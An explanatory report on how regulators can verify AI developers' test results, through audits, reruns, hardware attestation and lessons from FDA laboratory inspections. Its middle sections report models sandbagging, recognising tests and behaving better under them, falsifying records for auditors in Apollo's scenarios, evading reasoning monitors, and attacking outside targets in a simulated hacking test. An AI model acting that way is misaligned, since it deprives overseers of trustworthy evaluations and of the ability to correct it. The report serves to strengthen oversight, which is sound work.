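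The figure of 410 assumes that each run draws its own tasks at random. A replication uses the same tasks, so neither run can have drawn easier ones, and the checker can compare results task by task. Only tasks that the model solved in one run and failed in the other are evidence of a difference. If nothing has changed, each of these tasks is equally likely to have been solved in either run, like a coin toss. Suppose the model solved the same 12 tasks in the rerun as in the original, plus five more. All five differences favour the rerun, and the chance of five tosses all landing the same way is 1 in 16. This is stronger evidence than the first calculation gave, but it still falls short of the usual standard of 1 in 20. If all five also come from the 12 tasks where the tool had crashed, the crashes recorded in the logs explain the gap better than any statistical test.

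The checker can also run each task several times. Seven attempts per task (420 per set-up) would be enough to find out whether two set-ups produce different scores on these 60 tasks, even in the worst case, where all the tasks are equally hard for the model. If the model nearly always succeeds at some tasks and nearly always fails at others, results vary less and fewer attempts are enough. The developer's set-up needs the extra attempts too, because a precise rerun does not remove the chance variation from a published score based on one attempt per task.

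Repetition does less to support claims about the larger pool of hacking tasks, because the model still attempts the same 60. If *n* is the number of tasks, *k* the attempts at each and *r* the share of the variation that comes from differences between tasks, the results are about as informative as single attempts at *nk* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) separate tasks. If *r* is one half, ten attempts at each of the 60 tasks are equivalent to about 109 separate tasks, and more attempts could not raise that number above 120.

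The results of the NAAIMES hacking exercise are consistent with this. Testers ran two open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, ten times on every task. The uncertainty in the success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off. One model solved 49% of the InterCode tasks on some attempts but not others, and for the other model the figure was 57%, so the result of a single attempt at each task would have depended heavily on luck. Seah and colleagues caution that their intervals remained wide even with ten attempts, especially after they split the results by temperature, tools or prompt.

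### Why have reruns disagreed with reported scores?

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved over 25% of the problems in FrontierMath. Epoch tested the released model in April 2025 and got about 10%, according to *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025). Chance is not a plausible explanation for the gap. If both sets of problems were random draws from the same pool, the first calculation above would give a z of more than 4.

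OpenAI's test and Epoch's differed in several ways. Epoch pointed out that OpenAI might have used a stronger scaffold or more computing power, and that it had tested on a different set of problems, 180 compared with Epoch's 290. When OpenAI announced its result, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, said it came from aggressive computing settings. The two tests also used different checkpoints of the model. Candid.Technology's *OpenAI's o3 model scores lower than initially promised* quotes Wenda Zhou, a member of OpenAI's staff, as saying that the company had made the released model cheaper to run and more generally useful than the December version.

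Epoch's rerun showed that people should not expect 25% from the model they could use. It did not show that OpenAI had reported a false number, and it could not show how much each change had contributed. Epoch also has a tie to OpenAI, which commissioned the benchmark's 300 core problems, as Epoch acknowledged in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*.

A gap between two test results is much easier to explain when both sides share everything. In October and November 2024, the US, UK and Singapore AI safety institutes ran the same public benchmarks on Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. This was the first joint exercise of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which later became NAAIMES. The network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes the results. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the US team got 96.4%,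 the UK team 94.8% and the Singapore team 89.9%. All three had used eight worked examples in the prompt and asked the model to reason step by step. No one could have found the cause from the scores alone, but after sharing their code and logs, the teams traced the differences to how their scripts picked the answer out of the model's text and how long they let the answers run. Singapore's corrected score for the same model was 96.2%.

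The same teams also got different scores on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, this time because their methods differed rather than because of a mistake. The US team spent extra time improving its prompt and had the model reason before answering, and scored 82.7. Singapore and the UK used basic instructions and scored 77.5 and 73.3. Afterwards, members of the network discussed agreeing on methods before a test begins. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2025) covers their second exercise, which moved on to testing in different languages.

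In September 2026 the non-profit ARC Prize tested the same model with two different scaffolds and got very different scores. Its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark consists of puzzle-like games in which an agent has to work out the goal as it plays. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% with its standard scaffold, which gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it choose which notes to keep. The score was 99.9% with a scaffold suited to OpenAI's models, which preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. Constantin's *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026) notes that the higher-scoring run also cost less, at $18,817 against $26,098. Astra scored 96.7% with the second scaffold even when its reasoning effort was set to "none". In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3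 benchmark* (2026) had reported that the same two features tripled the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

A standard scaffold allows fair comparisons between models, and on that basis Astra's 62.7% was a big jump from Sol's 7.8%. News coverage exaggerated the jump by comparing Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, a mistake Constantin says her own publication also made. But 99.9% is a better measure of what Astra can do when someone uses it well. A regulator that tested Astra only with its own plain scaffold would have badly underestimated it.

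### What a rerun cannot show

These cases suggest that a regulator should respond differently depending on whether a checker's score is above or below the developer's. If it is well above, and the transcripts show that the model did not find a shortcut, the developer has underestimated the model. A score well below may only mean that the checker was worse at elicitation, so it is not a good reason to worry less. When the question is whether a model is dangerous, the higher of two sound results should usually count for more.

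A rerun can reproduce a misleading score. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of the benchmark's problems. Before that update, anyone could have replicated a FrontierMath score exactly without learning that the test was faulty. A replication of Astra's 100% on ExploitBench would probably also have reproduced the help that OpenAI suspects the model got from remembering old security flaws. A model that recognises a test and holds back may do so for the checker as well as for the developer.

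It is especially hard to show that a model lacks an ability. Even if a model fails a task ten times out of ten, its chance of success could be substantial, since a model that succeeds on a quarter of its attempts would fail ten in a row about 6% of the time. A model that fails all 60 hacking tasks could still have a true success rate of nearly 5% on the wider pool.

Models can also fail because of faults in the test itself. In the NAAIMES exercise, both models failed all ten attempts at an InterCode task that needed a file from the internet. Their virtual computer could not reach the file, though it opened normally in a web browser. The instructions for another task named the wrong file, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of such problems in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. Seah and colleagues thought the tasks could still be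 solved in other ways, but that the faults may have lowered the scores.

More attempts can strengthen a claim that a model lacks an ability. For *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, Epoch AI ran GPT-5 on the benchmark 32 times and concluded that another 100 tries would not uncover many more problems it could solve. It then combined these runs with others from many models and estimated that, together, the models would probably never solve as much as 70% of the benchmark. This is much better evidence than a single low score, but it applies only to the models and scaffolds of the time, on a version of the benchmark that still contained the errors. Constantin reported that by September 2026 OpenAI was crediting a newer model, Anthropic's Fable 5.1, with 78% on FrontierMath.

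## How can a developer, or its model, distort each kind of check?

The imaginary developer has a motive to keep its score at 12 out of 60, because three more solved tasks would put the model at the threshold for stronger safeguards. It would want a high score if it were advertising the same model to security firms, so the direction of any distortion depends on how the score is used. There is little public evidence of developers deliberately cheating on safety checks. Most of the evidence comes from a commercial leaderboard, from arrangements that would make cheating easy, and from experiments in which researchers told models to underperform or gave them a reason to.

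### Distorting a process audit

A developer can mislead an auditor without forging anything, by leaving out records. Suppose the model's true success rate on such tasks is 25%. It then has a 23% chance of solving 12 or fewer in a set of 60. If staff run five separate sets and hand over only the lowest result, the chance that it is 12 or fewer rises to 73%. The auditor could find the other four runs from the cloud bills, but only by knowing about every account the developer used. In early 2024, Casper and colleagues wrote that developers mostly tested proprietary systems in-house, "with selective disclosure of methods and outcomes".

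Staff can also write records just to satisfy the auditor. If they write a test plan after seeing the results, they can use it to justify whatever they did, including counting crashed runs as failures. A regulator could prevent this by having developers submit their plans before testing. Some drug laboratories have gone further and invented data, and text logs are no harder to fabricate.

The model could also produce bad records. Apollo Research's *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* describes test scenarios in which GPT-5 gave auditors falsified measurements to avoid regulatory violations. Apollo, which tests models for deception, found that the goals it gave GPT-5 in its instructions strongly affected how deceptive the model was. These scenarios are a reason to check a model's write-up of its own test results, though they do not show that GPT-5 falsifies records in ordinary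 use.

A developer that chooses its auditor can choose a lenient one, and the auditor knows this. The best evidence of how this affects an auditor's work comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to internal models and private information. Companies could not veto the report, an improvement on METR's earlier arrangements. But each could leave silently at any point before approving the use of its private information, and could redact that information. METR mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. It wrote that its need for good relationships with companies had affected the design of the exercise and some of its judgement calls. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the assessment.

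METR stands by its conclusions, and an auditor that admits to these pressures is probably not lenient. The admission is still worrying, because a less scrupulous auditor would face the same pressures and keep quiet about them. The pressure is greater if the developer also pays the auditor, and may be greater still for auditors on the developer's own staff. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023) suggests that internal auditors may go easy on a system to avoid seeming to slow down their colleagues, though Apollo sells external audits and so has an interest in that argument.

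A developer can distort even a strict auditor's check by narrowing its scope. If the developer asks only whether staff recorded the 60 runs correctly, the auditor can honestly say yes without considering whether the tasks were good or whether 25% was a sensible threshold. The developer can then advertise an independent audit, which Apollo calls "safety washing". A regulator can deal with this by setting the scope itself and requiring the auditor to list what it did not examine. METR's 2026 exercise is a useful model because it assessed whole companies and the models they used internally, so its scope did not depend on which products they were about to release.

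### Distorting a rerun

A developer can prepare a model for a rerun by training it on the test. On a test of ability, this raises the score. On a test of safety, the developer can train the model to refuse or behave well on the known questions. Casper and colleagues warn that developers with information about a test can change the model's output on the test cases without fixing the underlying flaw. A rerun would then reproduce the misleading result.

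The best-documented case of developers gaming an outside test involves a test of popularity, not safety. On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, people type a prompt and vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. A statistical model turns the votes into a score for each model, much like a chess rating. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied about 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They also collected 5,800 contests of their own to work out which companies had entered unnamed models.

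Singh and colleagues found that the Arena let a few companies test many private versions of a model at once, publish the best score and withhold the rest. Meta tested 27 private versions on the main leaderboard before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10 in the first three months of 2025. Singh and colleagues found no private versions from academic laboratories, and concluded that only some providers knew they could test this way.

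To measure the advantage, they entered two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, both of which had looked good in internal tests. Those scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. A company that published only the higher score would have gained several places each time, and with the identical copies the gain would have been pure luck. The identical copies' scores had margins of error of about 21 points either way. If these are 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical copies would on average score a little over 20 points above its true level.

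Singh and colleagues also showed that training on similar questions can raise a score even if the test itself hasn't leaked. Companies with models on the Arena receive prompts that people type there, and OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of them. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's final training from 0 to 70%, its win rate on a set of Arena-style questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the model improved little on other tasks.

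Several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which competes on the Arena, and they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared less often than its rivals. They disclose this, and the experiment with identical copies does not depend on anyone's good faith. The lesson for regulators is that a rerun's result is biased if the developer can see it before deciding whether it counts. Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every score permanently and limiting how many versions a provider can test at once, to a number such as three.

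A checker can also test the wrong model. Singh and colleagues point out that nothing guarantees that the version on the Arena is the one the public can use. In the best-known example, an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for conversation, ranked near the top, but Meta released a different version. The difference can be innocent, as when Apollo tested a "near-final" version of GPT-6 Astra because its three days of testing came before the release.

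Testing the right model can still give a misleading result if it has the wrong safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model, but Fable, the public version, has strong safeguards on hacking and biology, and only approved organisations can use Mythos. A regulator that tested Fable's hacking ability would also be measuring its safeguards. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* describes how this affected tests of an earlier version, Fable 5. When a task triggered a safeguard, testers could count it as a failure or send it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, recorded a switch to the older model on roughly 8% of tasks.

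Developers also change models after release. In its Astra card, OpenAI notes that its comparison scores for earlier models may come from later versions of those models and may differ from the scores it published at launch. A rerun before release therefore cannot show how the model people are using six months later would score. If a rerun after release does not match the developer's original claim, the developer can say that the model has changed, and may well be right.

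Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, is the hardest distortion to detect. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) reports that earlier research by van der Weij and colleagues showed leading models can follow an instruction to underperform on tests of dangerous abilities while still doing well on general ones. So a developer could in principle supply a model that solves only 12 of 60 hacking tasks however many times the regulator reruns the test.

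The model might also underperform on tests without anyone's instruction. In Apollo's artificial scenarios, GPT-5 sometimes did this to avoid losing abilities that would help it pursue a long-term goal. No published case shows a model hiding a dangerous ability from a regulator, but a successful attempt would go undetected.

### Models that recognise tests

A language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to recognise an emissions test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could recognise tests. They gathered 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model up to five questions about whether a transcript came from a test. Each model's score was how often it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. The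 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

The newest model from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI did better than its predecessors. Anthropic's models went from the small Haiku to the larger Opus, so size may explain part of its improvement. The most recent models in the study date from early 2026 and are several releases old.

These scores measure what a model can do when asked directly. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on what it would notice unprompted, if it answers honestly, which they could not check. The transcripts of real use came from public collections and may not resemble a developer's actual traffic. The results also depended on which model wrote the transcript. Every model they tested for this effect judged conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 the most realistic.

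Other measurements track how often models mention, unprompted, that they might be in a test. When Apollo tested Astra, the model's reasoning expressed awareness of a test in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. At the highest effort, Astra's figure was 50.6%. According to OpenAI's card, Apollo did not consider Astra's low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence for or against its alignment, because the model showed so much awareness of testing and there was so little time to test it.

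Apollo had similar doubts a year earlier about Claude Sonnet 4.5. Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025) quotes Apollo as saying it could not rule out that the model's low deception rates were "at least partially driven by its evaluation awareness". Anthropic left the full results of one set of tests out of its card for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model had recognised the scenarios so often that Anthropic did not trust the results to represent real behaviour. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes the passage.

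A model can notice a test and still behave as it normally would, so it matters how much awareness changes behaviour. The evidence is mixed. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote in its card for Claude Sonnet 5 that evaluation awareness had so far had "only modest behavioral effects". In November it reported a different measurement for Mythos 5.2, based on tools that read the model's internal activity. In 43% of audit transcripts, the tools linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objected that Anthropic had said little about whether awareness made these choices better or worse, or by how much.

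*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small outside experiment on how a model's behaviour changes when it is told it is being tested. The task tempts a model to take a forbidden shortcut. Fable 5.2 took it in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line explaining that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected the older Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The author did the work in a couple of days, tried one change to the prompt on one task, and called the results very tentative. But the fall from 34% to 7% is large, and a regulator's test may make it almost as clear to a model that it is being tested as that line did.

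OpenAI has some evidence to the contrary. It had Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, redo the last step of 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to earlier models. Monitors flagged 53% fewer serious misbehaviours by Astra than by Sol. The reduction was about 57% when OpenAI left out the tasks where either model had mentioned a possible test, so stated awareness of a test does not explain the improvement, though awareness that did not appear in the written reasoning still could.

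Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. The UK AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated hacking challenges where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident, and the model sometimes attacked outside targets. Astra often considered that it might be in a simulation. The institute said the results would be much weaker evidence about real situations if Astra attacked only because it had correctly concluded that it was in one.

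Most of this evidence concerns how models behave, whereas the 12 out of 60 is a claim about ability. A model that recognises a hacking test may try its best, as people usually do in exams. But if it holds back, neither the audit nor the rerun will reveal it, because the auditor will find complete and accurate records of a poor performance and the regulator's own run will produce the same result.

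Suppose a regulator initially thinks the low score has an 80% chance of reflecting a weak model, a 10% chance of coming from a faulty tool, and a 10% chance of coming from a model that is holding back. It builds its own scaffold, gets the same low score and rules out the faulty tool. The chance that the model is holding back then rises slightly, from 10% to 10 in 90, or about 11%.

### How well do the defences work?

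Secret tests are the best protection against training on the test. OpenAI worried that Astra had been trained on old security flaws, so it built a new version of ExploitBench from flaws of the previous three months. A regulator could make fresh tests in the same way, and would have to keep doing so, because running a test on the developer's servers may reveal the questions. Secrecy does not stop a developer from training on similar questions, and outsiders cannot judge the quality of tasks they cannot see.

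Unannounced tests offer more protection. If the regulator uses an ordinary customer's account, the developer's staff have no occasion to prepare a special version. But the regulator can do this only after release and only on the version with safeguards, and the model may still recognise the test.

More realistic tests are harder for a model to recognize as tests. When OpenAI replayed its employees' tasks with Astra, it used a second model to simulate the tools, then asked a judge model to pick the real transcript out of each pair. The judge picked the simulated transcript 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean that it could not tell them apart. Astra still showed signs of suspecting a test in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from a mixture of models. To run this kind of test, a regulator would need to get records of real use from the developer.

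Comparing hashes of the weights would show whether the tested model is the released one, but only a regulator with access to both sets of weights can do that. A matching identifier from the provider does not prove that the model is the same. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) found that some of the "system fingerprints" returned with answers were the same for models with different names.

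Transcripts sometimes show a model discussing the test or deciding to hold back. The absence of such remarks is much weaker evidence that the model was unaware of the test or did not hold back. Li and colleagues cite research in which models that do not write out their reasoning mentioned a test less than 1% of the time, though their behavior did not clearly suggest they were unaware of it. Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5's awareness of being tested was "not always verbalized".

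Written reasoning may also be becoming less reliable as a guide. OpenAI tested whether models could follow instructions about how to write their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. In medium-length reasoning, Astra did so 60.9% of the time and Sol 16.1%. Astra could also underperform when told to, in ways that evaded even monitors designed to catch sandbagging. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stresses that such findings come largely from tests in which staff instructed the model to evade monitoring. They show that the model can evade monitoring, but not whether it would do so unprompted.

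Another approach looks for suspicious patterns in the wrong answers. On a multiple-choice test with four options, someone who knows nothing will get about 25%. Someone who scores far lower must know many of the right answers and be avoiding them, and clinicians use this principle to detect patients who are faking memory problems. *Below-Chance Blindness* tried it on small language models told to do badly. They mostly favoured certain positions in the list of options, which can leave the score near chance, rather than avoiding the right answers. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) looks for that habit directly, but notes that a sophisticated model could imitate a normal spread of answers. Neither method would help much with the 60 hacking tasks, which have no list of options and no chance score.

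Checkers with deeper access can train a model further or add random noise to its internal workings to try to bring out an ability it is hiding. *Below-Chance Blindness* cites research in which noise recovered hidden abilities. If the score jumps, that is strong evidence of sandbagging. If it does not, the model may be weak or the method may have failed.

### Proving which model produced a result

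Some researchers want to replace trust in the developer with technical proof. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype that uses a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read or alter. The process has four steps:

1. The sealed environment produces a signed statement of exactly what software it is running, which the developer and the auditor can both check.
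2. The developer sends in the encrypted model, and the auditor sends in the encrypted test. Neither can see the other's material.
3. The environment runs the test and calculates a score.
4. The hardware signs a statement linking the score to the hashes of that model and that test, and the statement goes into a public log.

Users could later receive a similar signed statement with each answer, confirming that the answer came from the tested model. This would address two of the distortions above, because the developer could not see the questions beforehand or secretly substitute another model afterwards.

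The prototype ran on ordinary processors and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the $0.12 for the same model on a graphics chip. Schnabl and colleagues' figure of 21.7 times covers only the switch to ordinary processors, and the sealed environment roughly doubled the cost again. The researchers also had to compress the model because of memory limits, and it scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the full version.

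Overhead is now much less of an obstacle. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) puts the overhead of protected graphics chips at under 7% for a model of the size that Schnabl and colleagues used, and near zero for one about nine times larger. Availability is the bigger problem. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that none of the four large vendors it examined, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, offers this protection through the interface customers use to reach its models. Microsoft is working on it with OpenAI, and Amazon with Anthropic, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026). That report still calls the gap between demonstrations and production systems "substantial".

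An earlier proposal, from South and colleagues in 2024, avoids special hardware by using zero-knowledge proofs. With these, a developer could prove mathematically that a model with a particular hash had produced a particular result, without revealing the weights. Anyone could check the proof without trusting a chip maker. But Schnabl and colleagues describe this approach as orders of magnitude slower, which makes it impractical for a long test of a very large model.

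Hardware proof requires trust in the hardware vendor, and researchers have found ways to attack several of these systems. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* adds that the proof gives no protection against a provider that controls the whole system that issues it. Any update to the model also changes its hash, so a developer that updates its model every few weeks would need either a new test each time or a rule about which changes matter.

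Even a perfect proof would cover only the run inside the sealed environment. The developer could have tested ten versions elsewhere and submitted the one with the most convenient score. The scaffold could be poor, and the tasks could be irrelevant to real attacks. A model that deliberately underperforms would do so inside the environment too, and the hardware would sign its low score.

### Which distortions would only one method catch?

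The table assumes a competent auditor with access to the developer's records, and a competent checker who can run the model but not train it.

| Distortion | Process audit | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing the most convenient of several runs | Catches it if the auditor gets every run and checks the count with an outside source | Rarely catches it, because the gap is usually within chance |
| Setting the threshold after seeing the result | Catches it if the plan has a reliable edit history | Cannot catch it |
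| Consistent but false records | Misses them unless an outside source contradicts them | Catches them if the true score is far from the false one |
| Lenient auditor or narrow scope | Cannot catch it from within | Catches the resulting errors if someone else chooses what to test |
| Training on the test | Catches it with access to the training data | Replication repeats the error; an independent test may expose it |
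| Supplying a different checkpoint, or changing the model later | Catches it by comparing hashes in the test and release records | Catches it only by testing the released model as well |
| Sandbagging arranged by the developer | May find the instructions or training that caused it | Repeats the low score |
| Sandbagging by the model itself | May find signs in the transcripts | Repeats the low score |

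Only an audit is likely to catch selective publication or a threshold that moved, because neither changes the model's performance. A rerun protects better against false records and weak auditors because it does not depend on the developer's paperwork. If a developer reports that its model solved 12 of 60 tasks, an audit could find four unreported sets of runs, and a rerun could find that the model solves 40 tasks. If the model is hiding an ability on its own initiative, neither method is reliable, and the regulator would need access to the model's internal workings to have a better chance of detecting it.

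## What does the FDA learn by inspecting laboratory studies it did not run?

Like AI regulators now, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to judge safety evidence that comes from the developer. A manufacturer has to show that a drug is safe before the FDA approves it, and much of the early evidence comes from animal studies that the manufacturer runs or pays a laboratory to run. The FDA rarely repeats these studies. Since 1979 it has instead required laboratories to follow Good Laboratory Practice (GLP), a set of rules for planning and recording studies and storing their records, and has sent inspectors to check that they do.

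### Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories

GLP grew out of a scandal at Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT), which tested drugs and chemicals on animals for manufacturers and government agencies. IBT ran about 22,000 toxicology studies, more than a third of the testing by private US laboratories. In June 1976 an FDA team reviewed its records of a 22-month rat study of naproxen, an arthritis drug that the agency had approved that March. *Preclinical and Clinical Testing by the Pharmaceutical Industry, 1977* (1977), a U.S. Senate hearing transcript, lists the problems the team reported, including doubts about which animal was which, missing original records and departures from the study plan. IBT had also not told the drug's maker, Syntex, about all the tumours.

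Syntex gave the FDA three volumes of new data, including a reconstruction of the study, but the agency's staff still judged the study unacceptable. It appeared to be the only long-term cancer study of naproxen, and the FDA's acting head told the hearing that the agency would not have approved the drug if it had known about the problems.

Naproxen, which is still a common painkiller, nevertheless stayed on sale, because the law required the FDA to offer the company a hearing before withdrawing approval. The FDA had evidence that the application contained untrue statements, but none that the drug was dangerous. Adrian Gross, one of the inspectors, said there was no evidence that naproxen caused cancer, but that the agency did not know it was harmless either. Only a new rat study could settle that, and its results were not due until late 1978.

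Other IBT studies had similar problems. Gross told the U.S. Senate hearing that the FDA could not work out how many animals had been in a study of triclocarban, an ingredient of deodorant soaps. FDA reviewers found problems with a study of the antiviral drug Virazole without visiting the laboratory, because two reports on the same rats gave different numbers of deaths in the first six months. When the FDA asked IBT for a list of all its studies, the company would name only those its clients had submitted to the government, and the FDA had no legal power to demand the rest.

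Later accounts were worse. Schneider, in *Faking It*, described a room that staff called the "Swamp", where a faulty watering system drowned mice and soaked rats until they died of exposure. A laboratory assistant testified that he saw his supervisor make up body weights to fill gaps in the records. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) demanded that 235 chemical companies re-examine more than 4,000 of IBT's tests (Myers, vom Saal and colleagues, 2008, *Why Public Health Agencies Cannot Depend on Good Laboratory Practices*). EPA (1983) announced that many pesticides had needed lengthy retesting, and that a federal court in Chicago had convicted three former IBT employees of mail fraud and of lying to the government.

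### What the rule requires

The FDA published its GLP rule, 21 CFR Part 58, on December 22, 1978. *USA Population Safety at Risk*, an account by RQA, a professional body for quality assurance staff, reports that a wider FDA survey had found similar problems at other laboratories and that the rule took effect in June 1979. The EPA issued its own version in 1983, and the FDA revised Part 58 after evaluating data from its inspections (FDA, 1987).

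Most requirements in FDA's *Good Laboratory Practice for Nonclinical Laboratory Studies* (1987) correspond to something that went wrong at IBT. For each study, a laboratory must write a protocol that sets out the aims, methods, doses, precautions against bias and planned statistical analysis. A named scientist, the study director, signs the protocol and takes responsibility for the whole study, including the interpretation of its results. Staff can change the protocol later, but they must explain, sign and date each change and keep it with the original.

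Staff must also record observations promptly, sign and date each entry, and keep the original legible when they correct it. The rule defines raw data as the records needed to reconstruct and evaluate the study, so a summary is not enough. The laboratory keeps the raw data, protocol, final report and specimens such as tissue in an archive controlled by a named person. For a study that supports an approved product, it must usually keep them for two years after approval or five years after the company submits the results, whichever is shorter. It can discard fragile specimens once they are too degraded to evaluate.

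Every laboratory needs a quality assurance unit, whose members cannot work on the studies they check. The unit inspects each study while it is running, compares the final report with the raw data, and signs a statement of when it inspected the study and reported its findings. It also keeps a master schedule, which lists every study at the laboratory with its sponsor, start date and current status. The FDA could not get this kind of list from IBT, but laboratories must now show it to FDA inspectors.

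However, the rule exempts the unit's findings from routine inspection, which makes it easier for the unit to be frank with management. The unit also works for the laboratory it checks. At IBT, where managers took part in the fraud, a quality assurance unit that answered to them might not have achieved much.

### What happens in an inspection

FDA inspectors visit laboratories on a routine schedule and in response to complaints. They look at the facilities, interview staff, and choose one or more studies from the master schedule. They then compare each study's final report with its protocol and raw data, much as an auditor would trace the imaginary developer's 12 solved tasks back to the logs. If they find violations, they leave a written list of them, Form FDA 483, and the laboratory can respond. The FDA then gives the inspection one of three classifications:

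- "No action indicated" means that inspectors found nothing that needs correcting, or only trivial problems.
- "Voluntary action indicated" means that they found violations, but the FDA will leave the laboratory to fix them.
- "Official action indicated" means that the violations are serious enough for the FDA to act.

The FDA can send a warning letter, reject a study, or disqualify the laboratory. To disqualify it, the agency has to find that the laboratory broke the rules, that this damaged the validity of its studies, and that milder measures have failed or probably would. The agency can then presume that any study from that laboratory is unacceptable, even one from before the disqualification, unless the company relying on the study shows that the problems did not affect it. The FDA lacked this presumption with naproxen and had to make the case for withdrawal itself.

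If a laboratory refuses an inspection, the FDA will not consider its studies as support for a product, but the company must still submit the results if it was otherwise required to. A company therefore cannot avoid reporting an unfavourable study by sending the work to a laboratory that refuses inspections.

Inspections also let countries rely on each other's studies. In 1981 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, set up the Mutual Acceptance of Data system. A participating government must accept a chemical safety study from another participant if the laboratory followed the OECD's guidelines for that type of test and its principles of GLP. Each government inspects its own laboratories, and the others review its inspection programme. Some countries outside the OECD, including India and Brazil, also take part. The system spares companies from repeating the same animal study for each government,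 but it depends on countries agreeing beforehand on how to do the test.

### Reanalysing data and repeating studies

The FDA can also look for fabrication by reanalysing the data that companies submit. In September 2024, it sent warning letters to two Chinese laboratories that test medical devices, Mid-Link and the Sanitation & Environmental Technology Institute of Soochow University. The letters cited poor oversight and violations of animal-care rules, which inspectors can see on site. In a February 2025 letter to Mid-Link, the FDA concluded from its own data analyses, which compared the laboratory's results with those of other studies, that Mid-Link had copied results (FDA, 2025). FDA's *Notifications on Data Integrity* adds that Mid-Link had in several instances copied another study's results or created false or otherwise invalid data.

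Copied measurements are easy to recognise. If the weights of similar rats have a standard deviation of 20 grams and staff record them to the nearest gram, two rats would have the same recorded weight about 1.4% of the time. The chance of ten weights in a row matching between two studies by coincidence is therefore less than one in a billion billion. Copying would be harder to detect if the forger altered each number slightly.

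Mezher (2025) reports in *FDA admonishes Chinese device testing lab for falsified studies, copied data* that the FDA will reject all of Mid-Link's study data until the laboratory adequately addresses the problems. This also hurts device makers who relied on the laboratory in good faith. When the FDA announced letters to both laboratories over false or invalid data in May 2025, its commissioner warned that such data could delay patients' access to new devices.

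When the FDA cannot trust a study, it can require the company to repeat it. The best-documented example involves Cetero Research, whose Houston laboratory tested drugs for bioequivalence, meaning whether a generic drug reaches the bloodstream in the same way as the original. GLP does not cover studies in people, but the FDA also inspects laboratories that analyse samples from those studies. On May 3, 2010, three FDA agents arrived to investigate a former employee's allegation that Cetero had tampered with records and manipulated test data. According to Scientific American's *FDA Lets Drugs Approved on Fraudulent Research Stay on the Market*, the lead agent had visited many times over the previous decade for routine inspections. Cetero Research (2011) objected that it had itself discovered a few chemists recording inaccurate dates and times and had reported this to the FDA, so in both accounts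 the information came from people who worked there.

In July 2011, according to ProPublica, the FDA called the misconduct "egregious" and judged more than five years of the laboratory's tests potentially unreliable. It asked companies to repeat or reanalyse any of those tests that had supported a drug's approval. ProPharma Group's *Cetero FDA Action* explains that a company could have the original frozen blood samples measured again if the drug remained stable in storage. Otherwise, the company needed a new study. In April 2012 the FDA relaxed these demands for studies from March 2008 to August 2009.

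The FDA did not take any drugs off the market when it made this request, although it had approved dozens on data it now considered questionable. It had approved one of them five months after its inspectors reported the falsification. Pink Sheet's *After Ignoring Letters From US FDA, Teva And Cipla Will Have ANDAs* describes two generics whose makers had still not submitted replacement studies after six years. The agency then moved to withdraw its approval of both.

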